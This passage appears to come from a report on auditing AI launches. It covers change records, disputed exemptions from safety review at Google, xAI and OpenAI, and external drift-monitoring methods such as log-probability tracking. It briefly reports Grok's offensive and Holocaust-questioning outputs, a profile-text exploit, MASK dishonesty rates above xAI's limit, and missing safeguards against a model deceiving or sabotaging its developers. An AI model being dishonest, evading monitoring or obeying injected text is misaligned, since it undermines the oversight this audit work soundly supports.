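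Willison quotes a more serious objection from the developer Ian Bicking, who argued that a prompt tweak could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If so, the weakness was in the model, which is a good reason to test models under bad prompts as well as intended ones. But it doesn't justify leaving prompt changes off the list, because reviewers who tested the model only under the old prompt could have missed the behaviour.

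Prompt changes can also outnumber new models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted nine published prompt updates across five Claude models. Even trivial updates belong on the list, along with the reason for exempting any of them from review.

### The fields of a change record

A change record is an inventory entry that describes one launch event. It should identify everything that determines the product's responses, starting with the snapshot hash. For GPT-4o, the hash would have distinguished the April update from the previous version.

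The system prompt version needs more care because the prompt can contain personal details. Grok's prompt once began with the user's name, handle and location, as Willison noted in 2024, so a hash of the full text would have differed between users. The developer can instead hash the text after all the production code has run, with the personal details left blank. This would have detected the July change, which a hash of the prompt file would have missed. The record should also include settings, because a single parameter determines whether xAI's Grok 4 Fast uses step-by-step reasoning, with the same weights either way.

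A safety filter is separate software that blocks some inputs or outputs. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account posted that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Czopek reported. If xAI did this by adding a filter, neither the model's hash nor the prompt's would have shown the change.

Routing determines which model handles a request and in which product. xAI said the July fault affected only the @grok bot on X, so a record listing only "Grok" would have been too broad. Routing can also send requests to another company's model. In October 2026, Musk said xAI's Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' models (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). xAI presumably can't hash Anthropic's weights, so its record would have to identify the model by the name and version Anthropic gives it.

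The last two fields are the share of users who received the change and the dates and times when each share started and stopped. In May 2025 Grok also produced posts questioning the Holocaust death toll, and xAI did not clarify whether the unauthorised prompt change was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). With exact times, an auditor could at least have checked whether the altered prompt was active when Grok produced those posts.

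The table fills in these fields from the companies' public accounts. A dash means that the company reported no change.

| Launch event in 2025 | In service | Snapshot | System prompt | Safety filter | Routing and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April until the rollback | New | – | – | ChatGPT; all users by 25 April |
| GPT-4o prompt patch | From late on 27 April | Same as the update | New | – | ChatGPT; share not disclosed |
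| GPT-4o rollback | From 28 April, over about 24 hours | Previous version | Not disclosed | – | ChatGPT; rising to all users |
| Grok search instruction | Start not disclosed; reversed by 23 February | – | Line added | – | Grok 3; share not disclosed |
| Grok bot prompt | 14 May, for a few hours | – | Changed | – | @grok on X; share not disclosed |
| Grok upstream code | 7 July, 11 p.m., to 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | – | Changed in use but not in the published file | – | @grok on X; share not disclosed |

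OpenAI's single incident takes up three lines. The Sunday-night prompt patch was an emergency measure, and OpenAI has not explained what review it received. A sensible rule might let engineers make such a change first and require a review within a fixed time. The auditor would then test whether that review took place. Even the rollback, which looks safest because OpenAI had used the old weights before, may have produced an untested combination of old weights and a new prompt if the patched prompt stayed in place.

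Each entry also needs a reference to the review that covered it, or to the decision that it needed none. The Grok entries for February and May would have had no review or decision to cite, and the auditor is looking for such gaps. Someone who bypasses a review is unlikely to record the change, so the production system should create the record automatically when the change goes live.

### What has happened since

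xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after it switched off the bot. (A later section covers new models released under old names.) Within a week it had to change the prompt again, because Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. This time xAI posted the edits on GitHub. By November, the Future of Life Institute reported, the company was regularly publishing prompts for several Grok products, and the repository was still online in 2026. The institute found no such transparency from OpenAI, so outsiders could not have checked for another change like the Sunday-night patch by reading published prompts. (A later section covers ways of detecting changes from a model's answers.) The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to include the system prompt in the Model Report.

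Grok posted offensive messages again in August 2026 after users exploited their profile text, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). Such an attack doesn't require the developer to change anything, so the change record for that day could correctly be blank. An auditor would look for the earlier launch event, when xAI first let profile text reach the model.

In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, and its affiliates, alleging that Grok generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexualised images despite promised safety measures (Puri, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*). The states also say the company built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). A dated history of Grok's safety filters and modes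 would show which promised measures were running when users made the images.

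## Releases said to need no new assessment: Gemini 3 Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1

A developer may launch a model without a new safety assessment because it thinks that an earlier assessment still covers the model or that one of the developer's own rules doesn't apply. These decisions take launches out of the population, so an auditor has to test the decisions as well as the assessments. Google made such a decision in February 2026, and outsiders quickly disputed it. xAI's August 2025 release was slightly different because xAI tested the model, then released it despite a result over its own limit.

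### Deep Think from August 2025 to February 2026

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models reason for longer before they answer. Google had tested earlier versions of the mode separately. The August 2025 version had its own document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and Google's analysis of that version raised new safety questions, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it held back the new Deep Think for further safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model and says that safety tests in this mode gave results consistent with the company's original assessment.

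On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar logic puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. *Google expands Gemini Deep Think for research, APIs* (Tarre, 2026) reports that researchers and companies could also apply for API access, which Google had never offered for Deep Think. The accompanying *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives scores in mathematics, coding and science but no safety results, and it doesn't identify the underlying model.

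The missing safety results drew questions. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asking whether he had missed the system card, another name for a model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the account of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, which asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run "additional safety evaluations" and that these showed the model was safe to release. As thezvi summarises the corrected position, Google did not think the extra capability triggered its framework's requirements, but had run more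 tests anyway and would share them shortly.

On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, calls the model the "upgraded core intelligence" that made the previous week's Deep Think breakthroughs possible. On 27 February, Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in February's Gemini Drop* (2026) listed Deep Think as part of the Gemini 3.1 release.

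### Which model answered on 12 February

The Midas Project infers that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation. Gallagher writes that this "appears" to have happened, whereas thezvi states it as fact.

Google's phrase about "core intelligence" is the best evidence for the inference. The scores also fit, because Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so the mode would have needed to add only a small gain. But the spokesperson said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro. None of Google's documents identifies the snapshot Deep Think used between 12 and 19 February, and the 27 February listing would be equally accurate if Google had switched the mode to the new model on the 19th.

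Both accounts could be loosely true. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so a spokesperson might have used the older name for the new weights. The Midas Project is probably right, but proving it would require a snapshot hash.

### Google's trigger for a new assessment

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in force at the time. Under it, the company assesses the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and later versions if the model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It looks for such changes with capability evaluations, which include automated benchmarks and cover reasoning among other areas. It need not repeat the steps of an assessment where a previous one is "still appropriate".

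If Deep Think was running on a new frontier model, the 12 February release was that model's first external deployment, and Google had to assess the model. If it was running on a later version of Gemini 3 Pro, the need for a new assessment depended on whether the improvement was material. A rise from 31.1% to 84.6% seems material, but it may overstate the change because the lower score is for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. An auditor should compare the updated mode with the version of Deep Think it replaced.

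Google's case is strongest if the weights had not changed. Assuming they had not, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that anyone could already get more out of Gemini 3 Pro by using more computation on each answer. He thought developers should test a model with a large amount of computation from the start. The November assessment would then cover the update, provided Google had used a comparable amount in its tests. thezvi answered that if Google's method was appreciably better than what outsiders could build, the method needed its own tests.

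The earlier evaluations supported Google least on hacking. Google sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous. A model that stays under the threshold leaves what Google calls a "safety buffer", and Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level. But Gemini 3 Pro had already met the alert threshold for cyber attacks, solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set, so Google could not rely on the buffer in that domain to cover a more capable successor.

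When Google did publish results, they showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached none of the critical levels in a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. However, once Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of running it, the model did considerably worse in cyber tests with Deep Think than without.

Those results don't establish whether the assessment came before the launch, because the card gives only the month. If Google finished testing the right snapshot before 12 February, only the publication was late. If it finished afterwards, whether the launch was properly assessed depends on what the "additional safety evaluations" covered. Even if they covered too little, an auditor might struggle to call the launch a deviation, because the framework describes assessments both before and after deployment and sets no deadline for reassessing a later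 version. The criticism would then be of the framework rather than the launch. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the next version explains more clearly when and how Google reassesses new model versions, but it didn't apply to this launch because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates it to 17 April 2026, two months later.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

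xAI tested Grok Code Fast 1 and published the result, so the dispute is about a limit that it did not apply. In August 2025 the company released a full version of its risk framework. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the condition for deploying a system, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test of honesty. The rate is the share of questions on which a model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

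About a week later xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%. xAI said this result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general-purpose assistant. It also suggested that the rate was partly due to the model's safety training, which teaches it to answer any query that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited.

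xAI does not mention the limit in the card. It explains why the score seemed tolerable, which is weaker than documenting an exclusion. Gallagher reads this explanation as a claim that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but the rule as quoted has no exception for coding models. xAI also weakens its reason earlier in the card by saying that people can use the model for general chat, which it gives as grounds for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

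xAI's view has some merit. The company ran MASK through the API, without the software that lets the model use tools and edit files, so the score doesn't measure honesty in the setting xAI built the model for. Gallagher counters that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent. A more basic criticism, made in the LessWrong post, is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is correct, the limit is badly designed and exceeding it shows little about danger. Under the quoted wording, the launch is still a deviation unless someone with the authority had approved an exception beforehand.

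The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) points out that xAI's framework does not specify how exceeding a threshold leads to protective measures, so the auditor would have trouble deciding what should have happened next. The limit also leaves the sampling unit unclear, because the same weights pass or fail depending on whether step-by-step reasoning is on. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that xAI's Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, close enough to the limit that an auditor would ask how many times xAI ran the test and whether it reported every run.

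### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, a week before the Deep Think update. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards against malicious hackers sufficient.

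The Midas Project complained about a different set of safeguards. It said the framework also requires safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have these in place before deployment. The group alleged a breach of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing and governance process. The spokesperson also said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed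 this. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Calvin thought the relevant documents were not ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy, and that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

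In April 2025, before this dispute, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted the rule to mean that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. That reading favours the critics, though the "probably" gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the rule is ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

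The parties to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute disagree about what the review had to require, so an auditor would treat it as a question of how the control operated, not one of completeness. The model would appear on any list of OpenAI's launches, with a review attached, and matching that list against server logs would not help resolve the dispute. If the framework required the safeguards, the launch is a deviation that any sample containing it could reveal. Deep Think may be a completeness failure as well. If new weights went live on 12 February and Google's inventory first lists them on the 19th, a launch event is missing.

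### How to test a claimed exclusion

An auditor can start by establishing what was running. For Deep Think, this means the snapshot hash and reasoning settings behind the mode on 11, 12 and 19 February. If the hash on the 12th matches the snapshot that Google assessed in November, the spokesperson was right about the model and only the new settings need justifying. If it matches Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Midas Project was right. If it matches neither, Google served an intermediate version that needs its own evidence. (Doing this for every name over a whole year is a larger job, which a later section covers.)

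The tested snapshot also has to match the released one. xAI ran its honesty and misuse tests on the final version of Grok Code Fast 1, but it ran its tests of biological, chemical and hacking knowledge on a "near-release" version. The auditor would ask what changed between the two versions. TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* lists the public model name grok-code-fast-1-0825, which looks like the name of a dated snapshot, but the auditor would still need a hash to confirm that the tested and released snapshots match.

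The auditor then checks that the written exclusion cites the version of the rule in force at the time, and that the policy authorized the signer to approve it. A Google memo from 11 February would be evidence of a decision, while one from 14 February might only be a response to Calvin's question. The document system's log of the file's creation and approval times is better evidence than a date typed at the top.

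| What to ask for | Deep Think | Grok Code Fast 1 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Hash and settings on 11, 12 and 19 February 2026 | Hashes of the released, final and near-release versions | Hashes of the reviewed and released versions |
| Written decision | Why the November assessment was still appropriate | Why 71.9% was acceptable despite the limit | Why the misalignment safeguards were not required |
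| Approval | Name, authority and time, before 12 February | Name, authority and time, before the release in August 2025 | Name, authority and time, before internal use and again before 5 February |
| Evidence to recheck | Benchmark runs on the old and new modes; dates of the additional evaluations | All MASK runs; records of how customers used the model | Proxy tests of autonomy; Safety Advisory Group minutes |

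The auditor should then reassess the reason using the evidence that staff had at the time. Some reasons contain a forecast that the auditor can check against later records. For example, xAI expected little use of its model as a general assistant, and its API logs would show whether that was correct. A wrong forecast wouldn't make the original decision a deviation, but it would mean that xAI should have reconsidered the exclusion.

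An auditor may also want to search for other launches that the developer excluded for the same reason. If Google accepted "a new mode of an assessed model" as a reason in February, it may have accepted that reason for changes that attracted no attention. If an exclusion fails the test, or nobody recorded it, the launch goes back into the population, where a missing review counts as a deviation. Unrecorded exclusions are included because a developer could otherwise remove any unreviewed launch by saying afterwards that it had never needed a review.

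## Detecting unannounced model changes from outside

Drift monitoring means repeatedly querying a model from outside to detect changes in its behaviour. It gives an auditor a list of dates that the developer did not write and can't edit. For example, in February 2026 Google and the Midas Project disagreed about which model was running behind Deep Think. Anyone who had sent the mode the same questions every day could have checked whether its answers shifted on the 12th, the 19th or both. Researchers have cut the cost of drift monitoring to cents a year for some models, but it still can't identify what changed.

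### Comparing two batches of answers

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely token.

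Because of this randomness, two different answers to one question are not evidence of a change. The auditor needs a batch of answers from each date and must decide whether both could have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames this as a two-sample test. The test assumes that the distribution of answers on the earlier date, P, equals the distribution on the later date, Q, and rejects that assumption if the batches differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

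P can also come from a trusted copy of the model, in which case the test shows whether the API serves that model. Comparing an API only with its own past outputs is weaker, because it won't detect an unreviewed model that the developer deployed before monitoring began and has not changed since.

A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a given change. An hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year, so at a 5% false-alarm rate it would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a single unchanged API. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a one-off test, which lowers its power to detect small changes.

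### Benchmarks and text comparisons

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence of drift. It tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could identify which of 1,000 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, barely better than guessing, since half the numbers were prime. The June version had largely stopped working through the problem in steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

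OpenAI offered the two versions in this study as separately dated snapshots, so the study shows how much behaviour can differ between snapshots in one product line. It doesn't show that a fixed snapshot changed, although people often cite it as proof that OpenAI changed a model silently.

Gao and colleagues compared the text of the answers instead of marking them right or wrong. Their test counts the positions at which two answers match, then checks whether answers resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble answers in the other batch. With about ten answers to each prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against distortions such as quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is an address that serves a particular model) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from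 those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

They also fine-tuned a model on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia passages changed detectably. This helps auditors, who usually won't know what an unannounced update was for and so can't choose questions on the right topic.

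Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write reviews, news stories and tweets, then scored the text for features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They compared the two sets of scores for each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and can detect a wider spread even if the average stays the same. Testing many features again raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent features tested at the 5% level, an unchanged model would fail at least one test 64% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature would be tested at the 0.25% level.

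These methods can distinguish models, but they need a lot of generated text, which makes frequent checks of many APIs expensive.

### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection method that needs only one token of output per request. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a token with a probability of 61% has a log probability of about −0.5. An auditor can get these probabilities from a single reply, but would need many requests to estimate them from the chosen tokens alone.

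Log probabilities vary between identical requests even when nobody has changed the model. A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the calculations and hence the rounding. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, the log probability of each token fluctuated around a stable average. A monitor that raised an alert at any difference would therefore never stop, so their method compares averages:

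1. Send the prompt "x" to the API N times in each of two periods, requesting one token of output and its log probabilities.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. Where a reply omits one of them, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, because the omitted token can't have had a higher one.
3. Average each token's log probabilities in each period. Call the averages for token 1 a₁ in the earlier period and b₁ in the later one, and so on up to token k.
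4. Compute the test statistic S, the average absolute difference between the two periods:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

5. Pool all 2N replies, shuffle them into two groups of N and compute S again. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

If the model hasn't changed, the dates on the replies are arbitrary labels, and shuffling them should often produce an S as large as the real one. A small p-value means shuffling rarely does.

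The invented numbers below show the calculation for three tokens and four replies in each period.

| Token | Replies in week 1 | Average | Replies in week 2 | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.62, −0.60, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −1.60, −1.58, −1.62, −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.40, −1.42, −1.38, −1.40 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| = | −2.30, −2.34, −2.26, −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.36, −2.40, −2.32, −2.36 | −2.36 | 0.06 |

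S is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.12. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real division and its mirror image give an S of 0.12 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, and the auditor would reject the assumption of no change at the 5% level. A user would be unlikely to notice this change, in which the probability of "y" fell from 61% to 55%. With three replies in each period, there would be only 20 divisions, and the p-value could not fall below 0.10, however large the change.

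### Results on the benchmark and on live APIs

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They applied it to five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each test compared ten samples per prompt from the original with ten from a variant.

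The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that the method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
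| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so their difference in overall accuracy is uncertain. But one costs more than 2,000 times as much as the other, and that difference determines whether anyone keeps monitoring. An earlier public project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

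Log-probability tracking was also much better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas about one in 16 had to be deleted for the algebra questions to detect the change, and half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning.

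Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. For each endpoint, they compared two adjacent blocks of 24 hourly replies. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable because anyone can download the weights. Most of the endpoints in the study served such models, so the count partly reflects the sample. The other three included one change to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. The study found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

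The researchers could not determine how many of the 37 were real changes to a model, because nobody told them which were. In June and July 2025 they had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. An auditor with a right of access could have required an answer to the same question.

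### Detecting changes from output tokens alone

Log-probability tracking works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), removes this requirement by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely.

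At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt produces the same first token every time, usually even after a slight change to the model. With a border input, the top tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and variation between servers change which one comes first. A tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the first token is then the same every time. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes for an ordinary prompt, but with an exact tie, the signal from almost any small change grows without limit relative to the noise.

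The monitor finds border inputs by trying thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. It then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. For each later check, it sends five border inputs three times each.

The simplest test raises an alarm if either batch contains a token that the other lacks. If k tokens are tied, and the monitor takes n₁ reference samples and n₂ new ones, the false-alarm probability is at most:

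k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

For two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, the first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, the same as the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. The researchers therefore used a graded measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token shares in the two batches. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, three new samples from an unchanged model give an average distance of 0.25. A broken tie gives 0.5, and a completely new token gives 1. Averaging over five prompts makes these cases easier to distinguish.

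On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, reached only 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 live endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. Separately, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could match one to a public record, an entry in Together AI's changelog dated 29 January 2026. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with about twice as many parameters. The name in the customer's request stayed the same, so a customer who didn't read the changelog could have used the new model without knowing.

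### What an alert shows

An alert shows that one endpoint's replies to the chosen prompts changed by more than the usual noise, which can happen without any change to the weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends each endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and keeps a dated log of changes. In December 2025 it raised an alert for the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. A month earlier, almost every check of DeepInfra's copy of the model Kimi K2 had triggered an alert, while the copy run by the model's creator, Moonshot, triggered none. DeepInfra is unlikely to have launched a new model every few hours, so its servers probably caused most of those alerts.

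Some alerts have even smaller causes. In the log-probability study, one suspected change at the provider Chutes altered how tokens were spelled but not their probabilities, probably because of a cosmetic change in the software that converts tokens to text. Two other suspected changes each appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so an auditor who counted alerts as launch events would count each change twice.

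A change in settings can also cause an alert. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare its preferences with those of a trusted endpoint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Some models failed the test after a minor configuration change, even though their weights were the same. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test alone can't distinguish a new model from an added tool or a rewritten prompt.

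This is less of a drawback for an audit of launches, because a rewritten prompt may also need a safety review. Infrastructure faults can also matter to users. In 2025, faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The auditor should query the developer's own API where possible, because a reseller may have substituted a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 audit of unofficial resellers, found one whose "GPT-5" had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

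Many alerts will have an ordinary explanation, because developers expect to point aliases to new snapshots. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. According to Google's documentation, an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. In these cases the auditor still has to find the new snapshot's review, even though the alert doesn't reveal a broken promise.

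### From an alert to the change log

Suppose an auditor samples a hypothetical alias, "assistant-latest", every hour, and S peaks at 2 a.m. on 15 April. The developer keeps its inventory by product name, so the only entry dates from January. The auditor would ask for every change to the weights, system prompt, safety filters, settings, routing or servers behind the alias between, say, 8 p.m. on 14 April and 8 a.m. on 15 April. The reply should reveal snapshot B, which had no safety review.

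A developer can answer "Did you make any unlisted changes this year?" with a general assurance. It is harder to be vague about what changed on one alias during a specific twelve-hour period, because the answer is in the deployment system. The auditor should get a copy of the change log before revealing the alert dates, because a developer who knew the dates could add only the missing entries.

| What the records show for those hours | What the auditor does |
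|---|---|
| A new snapshot that is in the inventory, with a review | Checks that the review came first and covered that snapshot |
| A new snapshot that is not in the inventory | Adds the launch event to the population and looks for its review |
| The same snapshot with a new prompt, filter or setting | Looks for a review or a recorded reason for exempting the change |
| New servers or software, with identical weights | Checks the maintenance record and whether the review rule covers such changes |
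| Nothing | Repeats the test with more prompts, then searches other independent records |

Quantization changes a model's stored weights and therefore its hash, so the auditor should treat a newly quantized model as a new snapshot. Quantization could easily end up in the wrong row because engineers may describe it as an efficiency measure.

Public documents are a poor substitute for the developer's internal log. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight published release notes, which recorded new models and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. Only two published which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None let outsiders confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety evaluation.

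Internal hashes and outside monitoring also fail in different ways. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed settings and instructions that were not on the list of hashed components. Between 33% and 78% of the outputs changed, yet every hash check passed. When the researchers reworded the system prompt without affecting any output decision, the hash check failed every time. An outside monitor might have caught the first kind of change but would have had nothing to detect in the second.

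An auditor who starts work after the year has ended can't collect the missing replies, but outside archives may help. Leshin and colleagues publish their change events on a website, and Chauvin says in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that his team is still monitoring many APIs and plans a site with live results. Otherwise, the auditor has to start monitoring when the audit period begins. The auditor also needs written permission, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that ban benchmarking or could be read that way.

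### Why silence is weak evidence

An absence of alerts shows only that no change was large, lasting and visible enough to cross the monitor's threshold. In the worked example, the permutation test detected a change with an S of 0.12, but the field study's rule required an S above 1.0, meaning that a typical token's probability had to nearly triple or fall by almost two-thirds. The benchmark's success in detecting tiny changes therefore doesn't carry over to the 189 live endpoints.

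Even for large changes, the lack of detections at OpenAI is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The study covers a combined 6.9 years of observation across OpenAI's endpoints. If changes occur at random at a steady rate, detecting none in that time is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, half the average for the whole study.

Short changes are easy to miss. One that lasted three hours would affect only three of the 24 replies in a block and reduce S to about an eighth of its full value. The border-input study counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which would exclude an incident as short as the Grok prompt changes of May and July 2025. (xAI made the July change to the bot on X, so a monitor of its API might have found nothing anyway.)

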